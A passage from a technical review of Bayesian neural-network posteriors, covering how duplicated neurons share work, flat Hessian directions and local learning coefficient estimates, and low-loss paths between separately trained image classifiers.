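The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prior alone produces the same distribution. The squared length of a Gaussian vector with p + 1 entries follows a gamma distribution with shape (p + 1)/2, and dividing several such squared lengths by their sum gives exactly a Dirichlet distribution with α = (p + 1)/2. Neurons drawn from the prior and never fitted to data would therefore match too, if one measures shares by squared length. Rügamer's other check is more informative. He projected each copy onto the true neuron it represented, and the mean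 square of the projection was close to 1/k in a group of k copies. Nothing in the prior would make its draws depend on k in this way.

### Weights that return to the prior

The clearest case of the third finding is the linear network with one input and M hidden units. Kobialka and colleagues study it when the data have fixed the slope at β and the weights have a Gaussian prior with variance τ². Each weight then has mean zero and a variance that tends to τ² as M grows. The incoming and outgoing weights of one unit have covariance β/M, and weights in different units are uncorrelated.

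Integrating over the length of the incoming weight vector gives the exact variance for this model. The table uses β = 1 and τ = 1.

| Hidden units M | Variance of each weight | Covariance within a unit | Correlation within a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.914 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first row shows the two-weight product model. For large M, the variance is smaller than the prior variance by about 1/M. The paper gives the gap as order 1/M², which is too small. More data cannot change any of these numbers, because the calculation assumes the slope is known.

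For nonlinear networks, Kobialka and colleagues argue locally, replacing the network with its linear approximation around a well-fitting set of weights. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the training outputs with respect to the weights. If a small step v satisfies Jv = 0, the training outputs don't change to first order, and the approximate posterior variance along v is τ², as in linear regression with more weights than observations.

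They also checked how common such directions are in posterior draws from networks with one hidden layer. They grouped neurons with similar outputs on the training data and looked for a way to shift weight between them without changing their combined output. Shifts that barely changed it became more frequent as the network grew, and larger networks had them at almost every draw.

### The tube around the minimum-norm weights

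The balance theorem covers the full posterior, but the law for sharing work covers only the posterior conditioned on *minimum-norm* solutions. These are the weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that fit as well as the small network. Kobialka and colleagues condition on a thin tube around the surface that these solutions form and let the tube's radius shrink to zero, as Rügamer does.

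The derivation makes several assumptions:

- The small network fits perfectly at the lowest possible norm, and its neurons' outputs on the training data are linearly independent.
- The surface is smooth, and every point in the tube has a unique nearest point on it.
- The volume of the tube in the remaining directions does not depend on how the copies split the work.
- The shrinking procedure has a limit. The authors expect this but do not verify it for any particular ReLU architecture.

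The third assumption conflicts with the step that raises α from ½ to (p + 1)/2, because that step relies on a volume that depends on the split. The paper defines the tube as having the same radius everywhere, which weights each stretch of the surface in proportion to its area and leaves α at ½. The higher value requires a tube that widens in proportion to each neuron's length. Rügamer's samples support the higher value, so the law may be right for a reason other than the one in the proof.

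The whole calculation also assumes a fixed assignment of wide-network neurons to the original neurons they copy. A complete description would have to include every such assignment with its relative weight. Rügamer shows that any path along the minimum-norm solutions from one assignment to another passes through a point where some neuron's share is zero. Samplers that move in small continuous steps almost never hit such points.

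The largest gap is the assumption that much of the posterior lies near the minimum-norm weights. Kobialka and colleagues call this plausible and say that their analysis does not determine the shape of the full posterior. The linear network shows that the assumption can fail badly. With β = 1, every minimum-norm solution has a sum of squared weights of 2. In the posterior with τ = 1, the average sum is 18 for ten hidden units and 198 for a hundred. The minimum-norm weights have the highest density, but far more volume lies at larger norms. The tube describes the posterior well only when β/τ² is much larger than M, so for a fixed prior the description gets worse as the network gets wider.

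Rügamer states that the posterior does concentrate on the minimum-norm solutions as the number of observations grows at fixed width. The balance theorem contradicts this when there is more than one input. Applied to a single hidden neuron with p inputs and one output, it gives

E‖incoming weights‖² − E(outgoing weight²) = τ²(p − 1)

at every sample size, while the two terms are equal at a minimum-norm solution. For example, take a single ReLU neuron with five inputs, a true product of lengths equal to 1 and τ = 1. With endless data, the average squared incoming length is 4.37 and the average squared outgoing weight is 0.37. The minimum-norm solution has 1 for both. With a tighter prior, τ = 0.1, the averages are 1.03 and 0.99, and the minimum-norm weights are then a good summary.

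The posterior mode converges to the minimum-norm weights, but the posterior probability does not concentrate there. For a fixed prior, the exact posterior keeps some variance along the rescaling directions. Rügamer's experiments appear to show otherwise, since the variance within a single mode vanished as the data grew. Either the prior was tight enough to make the remaining variance negligible, or the chains, which started at optimised weights, moved too little along a valley that narrows with more data.

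### Why a wide network's bell curve is not the theorem's

Histograms of single weights in a wide network often look Gaussian, but this is not the Gaussian that the Bernstein-von Mises theorem predicts. The theorem's Gaussian narrows as data arrive, while the wide network's stays centered near zero with roughly the prior's width. In the linear network with a hundred hidden units and τ = 1, each weight has a standard deviation of 0.995 even with unlimited data. Extra width removes the separate peaks from the histograms and moves each weight's distribution away from the theorem's limit, towards the prior.

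The joint distribution isn't Gaussian either. Networks drawn from a Gaussian with the means, variances and covariances in the last row of the table would have slopes with mean 1 and standard deviation 9.9, although the data have fixed the slope at 1. The information about the slope is in the combination of all 200 weights and barely shows in any pair of them. In a related observation, Kobialka and colleagues found that the matrix of correlations between weights in their samples kept an intricate structure even though single weights looked like the prior.

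*Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior* (2022) finds a change of variables after which the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the joint posterior of all the weights and a standard Gaussian prior vanishes as the width grows. Because the new variables follow the prior in this limit, whatever the network has learned must be in the change of variables itself. The theorem concerns a different limit, in which the number of observations grows.

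Kobialka and colleagues also compared sampling with a Laplace approximation for the output layer, in networks with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. On the energy data, sampling scored 1.95 and the Laplace version scored −1.05. The Laplace version's typical error was only 0.065 in units of the target's standard deviation, but its score implies a predictive standard deviation of about 1.1, which is far too large. A poorly set noise level or prior scale could cause that as easily as the Gaussian shape could, so the comparison is weak evidence of how far the posterior is from a Gaussian.

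## Flat directions measured in large trained networks

For the network with two multiplied weights, one can show in a line of algebra that the Fisher information matrix has no inverse. That algebra is impractical for a network with millions of weights, so researchers measure the curvature of the loss around the trained weights using the *Hessian*, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. If the model is correct, the Hessian of the expected loss at the best weights equals the Fisher information matrix. A zero eigenvalue of the Hessian means that the loss is flat, to second order, along the corresponding direction.

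### Early Hessian measurements

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, computed every eigenvalue of the Hessian for small classifiers trained on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. Each network had one hidden layer of ReLU units, and the one with ten units had 7,960 weights. After training, most eigenvalues were near zero and a few were large. In larger networks the eigenvalues were more concentrated near zero, but the large ones were about the same.

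Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, trained networks of 4,022 to 5,510 weights on synthetic data with 2 to 50 classes. With ReLU units, the number of large Hessian eigenvalues was close to the number of classes by most ways of counting. With tanh units the pattern was much weaker, and the widest gap in the spectrum came after 2, 2, 2 and 3 eigenvalues for 2, 5, 10 and 20 classes respectively.

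To explain the peak at zero, they split the Hessian into two sums over the N training examples:

Hessian = (1/N) Σ ℓ″ ∇f ∇fᵀ + (1/N) Σ ℓ′ ∇²f

Here f is the network's output for an example and ℓ is the loss as a function of that output. They argue that the second sum is small near a minimum. The first sum adds N matrices of rank one, so for a network with M weights it has at least M − N zero eigenvalues.

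But these zeros come from a shortage of data, as in linear regression, and disappear once N exceeds M, whereas the theorem's third condition concerns the expected loss. This count of zeros is also too high for the Fisher matrix of a classifier. An image with ten possible labels can constrain nine directions, one for each free class probability, so the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images could constrain up to 450,000 directions, more than the 269,722 weights of ResNet-20.

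Confident predictions also flatten the loss. As in logistic regression, the curvature contains factors like p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 when the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.999. A classifier trained to a near-perfect fit can have small Hessian eigenvalues for this reason alone.

These networks had only thousands of weights, and *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) pointed out that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold in networks with millions. The data can also limit the posterior along a direction where the Hessian's eigenvalue is zero, as happens when the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance along that direction.

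### Sampling around the trained weights

The learning coefficient is the exponent that describes how fast the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the tolerance on the loss decreases, and it takes all orders of the loss's Taylor expansion into account. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines the same exponent inside a small ball around one trained setting w\*. It equals half the number of weights in the regular case and is smaller if some directions are flat.

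To estimate it, they sample from a flattened posterior held near w\*:

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w\*‖² ), with β = 1/log n

Lₙ is the mean training loss, β flattens the posterior, and γ sets the strength of a pull towards w\*. The estimate compares the average loss of the samples with the loss at the centre:

λ̂ = nβ · ( average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w\*) )

The value 1/log n comes from Watanabe's criterion WBIC, which has no such pull. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the pull leaves the coefficient unchanged under suitable conditions on γ.

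The sampler is *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, which is close to ordinary training with added noise. Each step is

w ← w − (ε/2)·( nβ·g + γ(w − w\*) ) + Gaussian noise of variance ε

where ε is the step size and g is the gradient of the mean loss on a random batch of examples. After discarding the early steps, one averages the loss over the rest.

On MNIST, a ReLU network with 1,863,690 weights gave an estimate of about 1,000. With 60,000 training images, nβ is about 5,450, so the samples' mean loss was only about 0.18 nats above the loss at the centre. An estimate of half the number of weights, 931,845, would require a rise of 171 nats per image. Guessing uniformly among ten digits gives a loss of 2.3 nats, so any estimate above about 12,600 would mean that the sampled networks do worse than guessing. With this much data, the estimate could not have come out near half the number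 of weights, so its low value doesn't show that most eigenvalues are zero.

### Networks with a known answer

In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula that gives the true coefficient for deep linear networks, which have no activation function. For example, a network with 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 50 units and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights. It computes a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 50, and such matrices form a space of 50 × (200 − 50) = 7,500 dimensions. The other 2,500 directions are exactly flat, because inserting any invertible 50 × 50 matrix and its inverse between the two layers of weights leaves the network's output unchanged. The coefficient is half of 7,500, or 3,750.

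Lau and colleagues tested their estimates on random deep linear networks with between about a thousand and 100 million weights. The estimates were close to the true values over the whole range, even when sampling started from trained weights instead of the true weights. This is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, but the networks themselves generated the data, so the model could represent the true distribution exactly. The paper's advice on tuning the sampler also comes largely from these networks.

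*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) ran the two-layer case with 100 inputs and outputs and fitted a curve to the estimates. Without any constant term, the curve is about 12% too low at rank 50.

| Network | Weights | Estimated coefficient | True coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, rank 50 (Lakkapragada) | 10,000 | about 3,300 | 3,750 |
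| Linear, rank 100 (Lakkapragada) | 20,000 | about 4,400 | 5,000 |
| ReLU classifier, MNIST (Lau and colleagues) | 1,863,690 | about 1,000 | unknown |
| Two-layer transformer (Lau and colleagues) | 3,355,016 | a tiny fraction of the weights | unknown |
| Pythia-6.9B language model | 6.9 billion | below about 325 | unknown |

The last row is a limit that follows from the settings in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025). The paper estimated the coefficient for the Pythia language models, which have 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, using nβ = 30. Guessing uniformly among the models' roughly 50,000 possible tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so an estimate above 325 would mean that the sampled models predict worse than uniform guessing. The choice of nβ therefore partly explains why the estimate is only a few hundred for a model with billions of weights.

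As an independent check, Urdshals and colleagues rounded every weight to a grid and looked for the coarsest grid that raised the loss by at most 0.5 nats. The number of grid levels grew linearly with the estimated coefficient over much of training, with R² of at least 0.98 after they left out some checkpoints. Both quantities rise during training, so the high R² is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Their theory predicts that the logarithm of the number of levels grows linearly with the coefficient, but the plots show a linear relation for the number itself.

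The estimates may be more useful for comparing models. Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-18 with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum. Most runs reached a training loss near zero, but those with higher test accuracy had lower estimated coefficients. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also presents the coefficient as a way to distinguish models with similar training losses.

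### Step size and the strength of the pull

One can work out what the estimate measures when the loss is quadratic. Along a direction with curvature h, the sampling distribution has variance 1/(nβh + γ), which raises the average loss by h/2 times that variance. The direction therefore adds

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

to the estimate. A sharply curved direction adds ½, as in a regular model, and a flat one adds 0. The cut-off between them is near h = γ/(nβ). For the MNIST network, with γ = 100, this is about 0.02. For the Pythia models, with γ = 300, it is 10.

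| Curvature h | MNIST settings (nβ = 5,450, γ = 100) | Same nβ, γ = 1 | Pythia settings (nβ = 30, γ = 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.0005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.18 | 0.000005 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the direction in the last row is singular, and each of the others would add ½ to the estimate with unlimited data. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) calls the estimate a "degeneracy-aware effective parameter count". The table suggests that it counts the directions above a cut-off that the experimenter chooses, with each direction adding ½.

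The table assumes that the chain has run long enough for each direction to settle, which takes roughly 1/(ε(nβh + γ)) steps. In the ResNet-18 experiments, γ was 1, the step size was 0.0000002 and most chains had 3,000 steps. With 50,000 images, a direction with curvature 0.01 would need about 106,000 steps, so after 3,000 it has reached only 3% of its final contribution. When the pull is this weak, the step size and the chain length determine the cut-off instead.

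Lau and colleagues accordingly call the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain does not settle and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the estimate is too high or the computation overflows. They recommend a step size at which a standard acceptance test would accept 90% to 95% of the moves. (Their instruction to raise the step size when acceptance falls below that range is the wrong way round, because low acceptance is a symptom of steps that are too large.)

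If γ, the strength of the pull toward the centre, is too large, the pull overwhelms the loss gradient. With a weak pull, the chain can move to weights with a lower loss than the centre, which makes the estimate of the local learning coefficient negative. Lau and colleagues suggest a γ between 1 and 10 when sampling goes wrong, but they used 100 for the MNIST network and the transformer.

Other groups have had the same difficulties. *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, found that samplers that adapt the step size to each weight did best, and that some runs failed numerically. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes scanning the settings for a range where the estimate stays constant. By the formula above, such a range exists when few eigenvalues lie near the cut-off.

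### Small eigenvalues that are not zero

The theorem could still apply to these networks despite the measurements. A real image classifier is probably misspecified, and its expected loss could then have a minimum that is isolated, apart from symmetric copies, with Hessian eigenvalues that are tiny but positive. In that case, Kleijn and van der Vaart's version of the theorem for misspecified models could apply near each copy, and the posterior there would become approximately Gaussian at some extremely large n.

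Polynomial regression is a regular model that can look singular. Lakkapragada estimated the learning coefficient for polynomials of degree 1 to 1,000 and got less than half the degree, with a larger shortfall when the inputs covered a narrower interval. The paper attributes this to different polynomial coefficients giving the same function when the inputs are restricted, but that cannot be right, because two polynomials that agree on an interval have the same coefficients.

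Small eigenvalues are a better explanation. With inputs spread uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, the average of x²⁰ is about 0.000000045. If the noise variance and the prior variance are both 1, the data need about 22 million observations to match the prior's information about the coefficient of x¹⁰, even when every other coefficient is known. (The experiment used 500 examples, so polynomials of degree 500 or more also had exact zeros on the training data.)

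For a posterior at a given sample size, the size of n·h relative to the prior's precision matters more than whether h is exactly zero. As in linear regression, if the loss is quadratic and the prior has variance τ², the posterior variance along a direction of curvature h is

1/(n·h + 1/τ²)

With a prior standard deviation of τ = 1 and n = 50,000, a direction with curvature h = 0.1 has a posterior standard deviation of 0.014. With h = 10⁻⁹ it is 0.99998, and with h = 0 it is 1. No experiment on the posterior could distinguish the last two, and at h = 10⁻⁹ the data would not contribute as much precision as the prior until n reached a billion. If the weight decay is fixed, the prior tightens as n grows, so it dominates the posterior at every sample size along any direction whose curvature is well below the weight decay.

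The posterior can be far from Gaussian even when the data outweigh the prior. Suppose the expected loss along a direction is hx²/2 + x⁴/4, with h = 0.0001. The data outweigh a prior with τ = 1 once n is well above 10,000. But at n = 1,000,000, the theorem's Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.1. At x = 0.1, the quartic term adds 25 nats to the total loss over the data and the quadratic term only half a nat. The quadratic term dominates at one standard deviation only when n is much larger than 1/h², which is 100 million.

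### Telling exact flatness from slow convergence

Some directions are certainly flat at every n because of symmetries in the network. Each ReLU neuron can be rescaled without changing the network's output, so the MNIST network, with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, has at least 2,048 flat directions. Lau and colleagues' transformer has more. Each of its 16 attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, contains two pairs of weight matrices that multiply through a 32-dimensional space. Inserting an invertible 32 × 32 matrix and its inverse between the matrices of a pair leaves their product unchanged, which gives 1,024 flat directions per pair and 32,768 in total.

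The third condition therefore fails exactly in these networks, whatever the data. But the number of flat directions due to symmetries is only about 0.1% of the number of weights in the MNIST network and 1% in the transformer. The remaining flat directions could be exactly flat or only nearly flat.

Lau and colleagues tested whether their estimator is invariant under the ReLU rescaling symmetry. They rescaled two adjacent layers of small networks by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed the same within statistical error. They had to set the sampler's step size for each layer by hand to match the rescaling, so the test confirms the theory for directions already known to be flat but does not find new ones.

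Changing nβ could show whether the remaining directions are exactly flat or have tiny positive curvature. As nβ grows, the estimate should level off if they are flat and keep climbing towards half their number if they are curved. Urdshals and colleagues report that their estimates do change with β, although in theory its effect cancels, and they cite a proof in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) that β acts as a resolution setting for the loss surface. Slow convergence would produce this pattern, but so could chains that have not settled. The practical obstacle, according to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), is that a larger nβ reduces the bias of the estimate but slows the chain's movement and makes the result noisier.

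*Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) proposes a test that needs no sampling and distinguishes "sloppy" directions from "dead" ones. As the weights approach a perfect fit, the Fisher information levels off at a small positive value along a sloppy direction and falls to zero along a dead one. If the expected loss along the approach grows as t²ᵏ, where t is the distance from the perfect fit, the Fisher information along a dead direction falls as t²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾. In the two-weight network with a true slope of zero, the loss grows as t⁴ along the diagonal a = b and the Fisher information there falls as t². Numerical checks on three controlled families of models gave the predicted rates. However, the test assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the data distribution exactly, and the objection is that no setting does so for real data.

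## Curved low-loss paths between separately trained image classifiers

The Hessian and the learning coefficient describe the loss near one trained network, so they do not show whether the flat region there reaches a second network trained from different random weights. In 2018, two groups independently found curves of nearly constant training loss between such networks, although the loss along the straight line between them is very high. Researchers call this mode connectivity.

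### Training the bend of a curve

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained two classifiers with the same architecture from different random starting weights. Call the resulting weight vectors w₁ and w₂. They then introduced a third vector θ, with as many entries as the network has weights, and used it to define a curve. One option is the quadratic Bezier curve

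φ(t) = (1 − t)² w₁ + 2t(1 − t) θ + t² w₂, with t from 0 to 1

which leaves w₁ in the direction of θ, bends, and arrives at w₂ from the direction of θ. The other option is two straight pieces that meet at θ. The ends stay fixed, and each training step changes only θ. For the Bezier curve the steps are:

1. Draw t at random between 0 and 1 and compute the weights φ(t).
2. Run a batch of training images through the network with those weights and compute the gradient g of the loss.
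3. Multiply g by 2t(1 − t), the rate at which φ(t) moves with θ, and use the result for an ordinary gradient step on θ.

These steps lower the loss averaged over t. This differs from the average over the curve's length, because equal changes in t can cover different lengths of the curve, but the two averages were nearly equal in all of the experiments. One pass over the data usually took less than 50% longer than in ordinary training.

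The table gives training losses for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes. VGG-16 is a 16-layer convolutional network, and the ResNets are residual networks with 158 and 164 layers. The losses include the weight-decay penalty, so they are values of the mean regularised loss L(θ), which converts directly to log posterior density.

| Network and data | At the ends | Highest on the Bezier curve | Highest on the straight line |
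|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.080 | 0.098 | 5.53 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 4.94 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 2.61 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 2.57 |

Guessing uniformly among the classes gives a loss of 4.6 on CIFAR-100 and 2.3 on CIFAR-10, so the worst networks on the straight lines have a higher loss than guessing. For ResNet-164, the highest loss on the two-piece line was 0.109, slightly higher than on the Bezier curve. Test error was 24.4% at the endpoints and at most 26.1% on either path.

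More than one such curve can connect the same two networks. Garipov and colleagues trained two paths, each made of two straight segments, between the same pair of VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10. The bends in the two paths were 29.6 apart in weight space, and the two networks were 50 apart.

### The nudged elastic band

In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) borrowed a method that chemists use to estimate the energy a group of atoms needs to move from one stable arrangement to another. They placed a chain of networks, called pivots, between two trained networks and moved the pivots to lower the loss.

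In the simplest version, springs link neighboring pivots and every pivot slides downhill. If the springs are soft, the pivots slide away from the highest part of the path, which is the part of interest. If they are stiff, the chain straightens and cuts across high ground. The *nudged elastic band* avoids both problems by splitting the forces. The loss pushes each pivot only at right angles to the chain, and the springs act only along it. Draxler and colleagues replaced the springs by respacing the pivots at every step, so the update for pivot i is

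pᵢ ← pᵢ − γ · ( gᵢ − (gᵢ · τᵢ) τᵢ )

where γ is the learning rate, gᵢ is the gradient of the loss at pᵢ, and τᵢ is a vector of length 1 along the chain, pointing from pivot i to a neighbor or back.

The search began with a few pivots on the straight line between the two trained networks and ran for 14 rounds of 1,000 or 2,000 steps. After each round, it measured the loss at nine points between neighboring pivots and added a pivot wherever the loss rose too far above the value interpolated from the pivots on either side. For a ResNet-20, the first four rounds reduced the highest loss on the path by a factor of five.

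The method can get stuck on a poor path, so they trained ten networks per architecture and looked for detours through other networks. If the loss never exceeds 0.03 on the path from network A to B, or 0.05 on the path from B to C, it never exceeds 0.05 on the path from A to C through B. They first joined one network to all the others, then tried to replace the worst link with a better detour. The highest loss on each path they found is an upper bound, since a lower path may exist.

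The next table converts some of their results to nats by multiplying the rise in mean cross-entropy by 50,000, the number of images. This loss excludes the weight penalty, so the rise measures only the fall in log-likelihood.

| Network | CIFAR-10: ends → highest | Nats | CIFAR-100: ends → highest | Nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer, 12 channels | 0.5428 → 0.6381 | 4,765 | 1.6167 → 1.9029 | 14,310 |
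| ResNet-20 | 0.0162 → 0.0324 | 810 | 0.3528 → 0.5442 | 9,570 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.0022 → 0.0141 | 595 | 0.0428 → 0.2978 | 12,750 |
| DenseNet-40-12 | 0.0008 → 0.0046 | 190 | 0.0101 → 0.0808 | 3,535 |

Draxler and colleagues conclude that barriers essentially vanish in deep, wide networks. In support of this, test error rose by at most 0.5 percentage points for the deep networks on CIFAR-10. The trend with depth is less regular when barriers are measured in nats. On CIFAR-100, the barrier is higher for ResNet-56 than for ResNet-20, although part of the difference may come from the path search rather than the loss surface.

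### Different functions along one path

The networks along the low-loss curves found in 2018 make different mistakes. The evidence comes from *ensembles*, which average the predictions of several networks. For ResNet-164, Garipov and colleagues averaged 50 equally spaced networks on a path of two straight segments and got a test error of 21.03%, against 22.0% for averaging only the two end networks. Averaging copies of one function would have left the error at about 24.4%. These curves therefore differ from the low-loss paths produced by rescaling ReLU neurons, where every network computes the same function.

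Three independently trained networks reached an error of 21.01%. The two-piece line is also built from three trained weight vectors, so the points between the bend and the ends seem to add little. But correcting the overconfidence of the networks at those points lowered the error to 20.7%.

A Gaussian fitted at one end of these curves may therefore leave out functions that fit the training data almost as well, whereas one fitted at a symmetric copy of a tanh network leaves out only other copies that compute the same functions.

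Garipov and colleagues also describe a trivial path that keeps accuracy constant. In a ReLU network without batch normalisation, one can shrink all the weights of the first network to zero and then grow the weights of the second from zero. The path replaces the weights Wᵢ and biases bᵢ of layer i with t·Wᵢ and tⁱ·bᵢ, which multiplies the outputs of an L-layer network by tᴸ. The ranking of the classes, and so the predicted label, stays the same until t reaches 0, but the loss rises to that of uniform guessing. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the log posterior density at zero is about 113,000 nats lower than at the ends, compared with 126,000 nats lower on the straight line. Constant accuracy along a path is therefore not evidence that the posterior density stays high.

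### From a small loss to a large drop in density

For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, the regularised loss rises by 5.45 on the straight line and by 0.018 on the Bezier curve. With 50,000 training images, the drops in log posterior density are

- straight line: 50,000 × 5.45 = 272,500 nats
- Bezier curve: 50,000 × 0.018 = 900 nats

A drop of 900 nats reduces the density by a factor of about 10³⁹¹, so a curve that looks flat on a plot of the loss can lie far below the peak in density. If the posterior were over only a handful of parameters, the curve would pass through a region with negligible posterior probability.

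The curve's drop of 900 nats in log posterior density is small for a network with more than a million weights. A typical draw from a d-dimensional Gaussian is about d/2 nats below the peak, with a standard deviation of √(d/2) between draws. ResNet-164 has about 1.7 million weights in its standard layout of three stages, each with 18 blocks of three convolutions. If its posterior were Gaussian, a typical draw would lie about 860,000 nats below the peak, with a standard deviation of about 930 nats. The curve's drop is about a thousandth of that typical drop and about the same size as the standard deviation.

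The curve may be close to where most of the posterior probability lies, or at least not separated from it by a large drop in density. The trained networks at its ends are themselves not typical posterior samples, because training moves the weights towards high density.

The same comparison does not rule out the straight line, since 272,500 is also well below 860,000. Ruling it out takes a separate argument based on the networks' predictions. Every network with a cross-entropy above 4.6 has a likelihood below e^(−230,000), so the total posterior weight of these networks (prior times likelihood, before dividing by Z) is at most e^(−230,000). Networks with a cross-entropy below 0.1 have a total weight of at least e^(−5,000) times their prior probability. The posterior therefore puts very little probability on the middle of the line if the well-fitting networks have a prior probability well above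 e^(−225,000). Suppose the data constrain 20,000 directions to a thousandth of their prior width and leave the rest free. The prior probability is then around e^(−138,000), and the condition holds. With 40,000 such directions, this argument would no longer exclude the middle of the line.

### Batch normalisation and data augmentation

All of these conversions treat n·L as minus the log posterior density, which is not quite right for networks trained in the usual way.

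*Batch normalisation* subtracts the mean of a unit's output and divides by its standard deviation. During training it computes both over the current batch of images, so the network's prediction for one image depends on the other images in the batch, and the likelihood is no longer a product with one factor per image. Garipov and colleagues recomputed the means and standard deviations for each network on a path with an extra pass over the data. This makes the loss well defined, but the prediction for one image still depends on the others.

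Batch normalisation also means that the ends of a path need not be modes. Multiplying the weights that feed a normalised unit by any positive number leaves the network's output essentially unchanged, but halving them removes three quarters of their penalty. If their penalty made up 0.04 of the 0.080 for ResNet-164, halving them would raise the log posterior density by 1,500 nats, more than it drops along the whole curve.

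The VGG-16 networks are a cleaner case because they had no batch normalisation. But the networks at the ends of the Bezier curve weren't modes either, because the optimiser had not reached the bottom of the loss valley. On CIFAR-10, the lowest loss on the curve was 0.028, against 0.040 at the ends, so the log density was 600 nats higher at the best point on the curve than at the ends.

*Data augmentation* trains the network on random variations of each image. The standard version for CIFAR shifts an image by up to four pixels in each direction and sometimes mirrors it, which gives 162 variants. Nobody knows how many independent observations these amount to. Counting each original image once gives the 900 nats above, and counting every variant gives 146,000. Neither count gives the exact log-likelihood of a data set, since the variants of an image are far from independent. The augmented loss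 can still define a generalised posterior in Miller's sense, but the width of that posterior depends on an arbitrary choice of n. The comparison between the curve and the straight line is more reliable, because changing n multiplies both drops by the same factor.

### Theorems on connected low-loss sets

In the two-unit linear network, the spare unit took over while the other changed sign. Draxler and colleagues offer the same explanation for their paths, using the example of a network that computes exclusive-or. Two of its hidden neurons cannot swap roles without the network misclassifying a point on the way, unless a third neuron temporarily takes the role of one of them. Consistent with this explanation, the drop for their single-layer classifiers on CIFAR-10 falls from 4,765 nats with 12 channels to 2,880 with 96.

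Freeman and Bruna (2016), in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, had already proved a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They also showed that it can fail with two hidden units. When the inputs come from two narrow clusters and each unit splits one cluster, the units can't exchange clusters without passing through a point where their incoming weights are parallel, and the squared error there is at least ½. With more units, two networks with loss at most λ are joined by a path whose loss never exceeds the larger of λ and ε, where ε shrinks as the network gets wider.

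Baturin (2026), in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, extends the result from squared error to convex losses whose slope is bounded, such as binary cross-entropy. The path follows the same plan in both papers:

1. In a wide network, some hidden units have nearly identical incoming weights. Merge a cluster of them into one unit by adding up their outgoing weights. The function changes slightly, and several units become free.
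2. Give the free units the incoming weights of a small reference network that fits well. Their outgoing weights are zero, so the function does not change.
3. Move all the outgoing weights in a straight line to those of the reference network. With the incoming weights fixed, the loss is convex in the outgoing ones, so it cannot rise above the higher of the two ends.
4. Do the same from the other trained network, and join the two paths at the reference network.

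The loss can rise only because merging units changes the function or because the reference network may fit worse than the endpoint networks.

The units' incoming directions lie on a sphere, which in many dimensions has room for many directions that are far apart. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly as the number of inputs p grows. In Freeman and Bruna's result, the bound ε is of order m^(−1/p) for m hidden units. A CIFAR image has 3,072 input numbers, so halving the bound would take 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, times as many units. Baturin improves the rate to m^(−1/(p−1)) for a fixed loss level above the best achievable one, and proves a rate of m^(−1/(p+1)) for levels that approach the best. With a single input, the set is exactly connected when there are four or more units.

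These bounds apply to the mean loss, but the barrier in the log posterior is n times larger. Keeping that barrier to at most 10 nats with 50,000 examples requires an ε of at most 0.0002. If the constant in Baturin's second rate is 1 and the network has four inputs, the bound guarantees this only with about 3 × 10¹⁸ hidden units. When the width stays fixed and n grows, as in the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, any nonzero barrier in the expected loss eventually separates the two networks. A rise of 0.018, which is 900 nats with 50,000 images, would be 18,000 nats with a million. So the 2018 experiments show what the posterior may look like at the sample sizes people use, but they can't show that the theorem's uniqueness condition fails in the limit.

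The bounds are pessimistic. Baturin trained networks with up to four inputs on 384 synthetic data points and searched for paths between them. For 720 pairs of networks with at least 16 hidden units, the loss along the best path rose at most 0.0000166 above the chosen level, or 0.006 nats over the whole data set if the loss is read as a negative log-likelihood. The median rise along the straight line between the networks was 0.048, or 18 nats.

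Baturin's model keeps the incoming weights inside a ball of radius 1 and penalises the absolute values of the outgoing weights. This corresponds to a uniform prior on the incoming weights and a Laplace prior on the outgoing weights, instead of the usual Gaussian prior.

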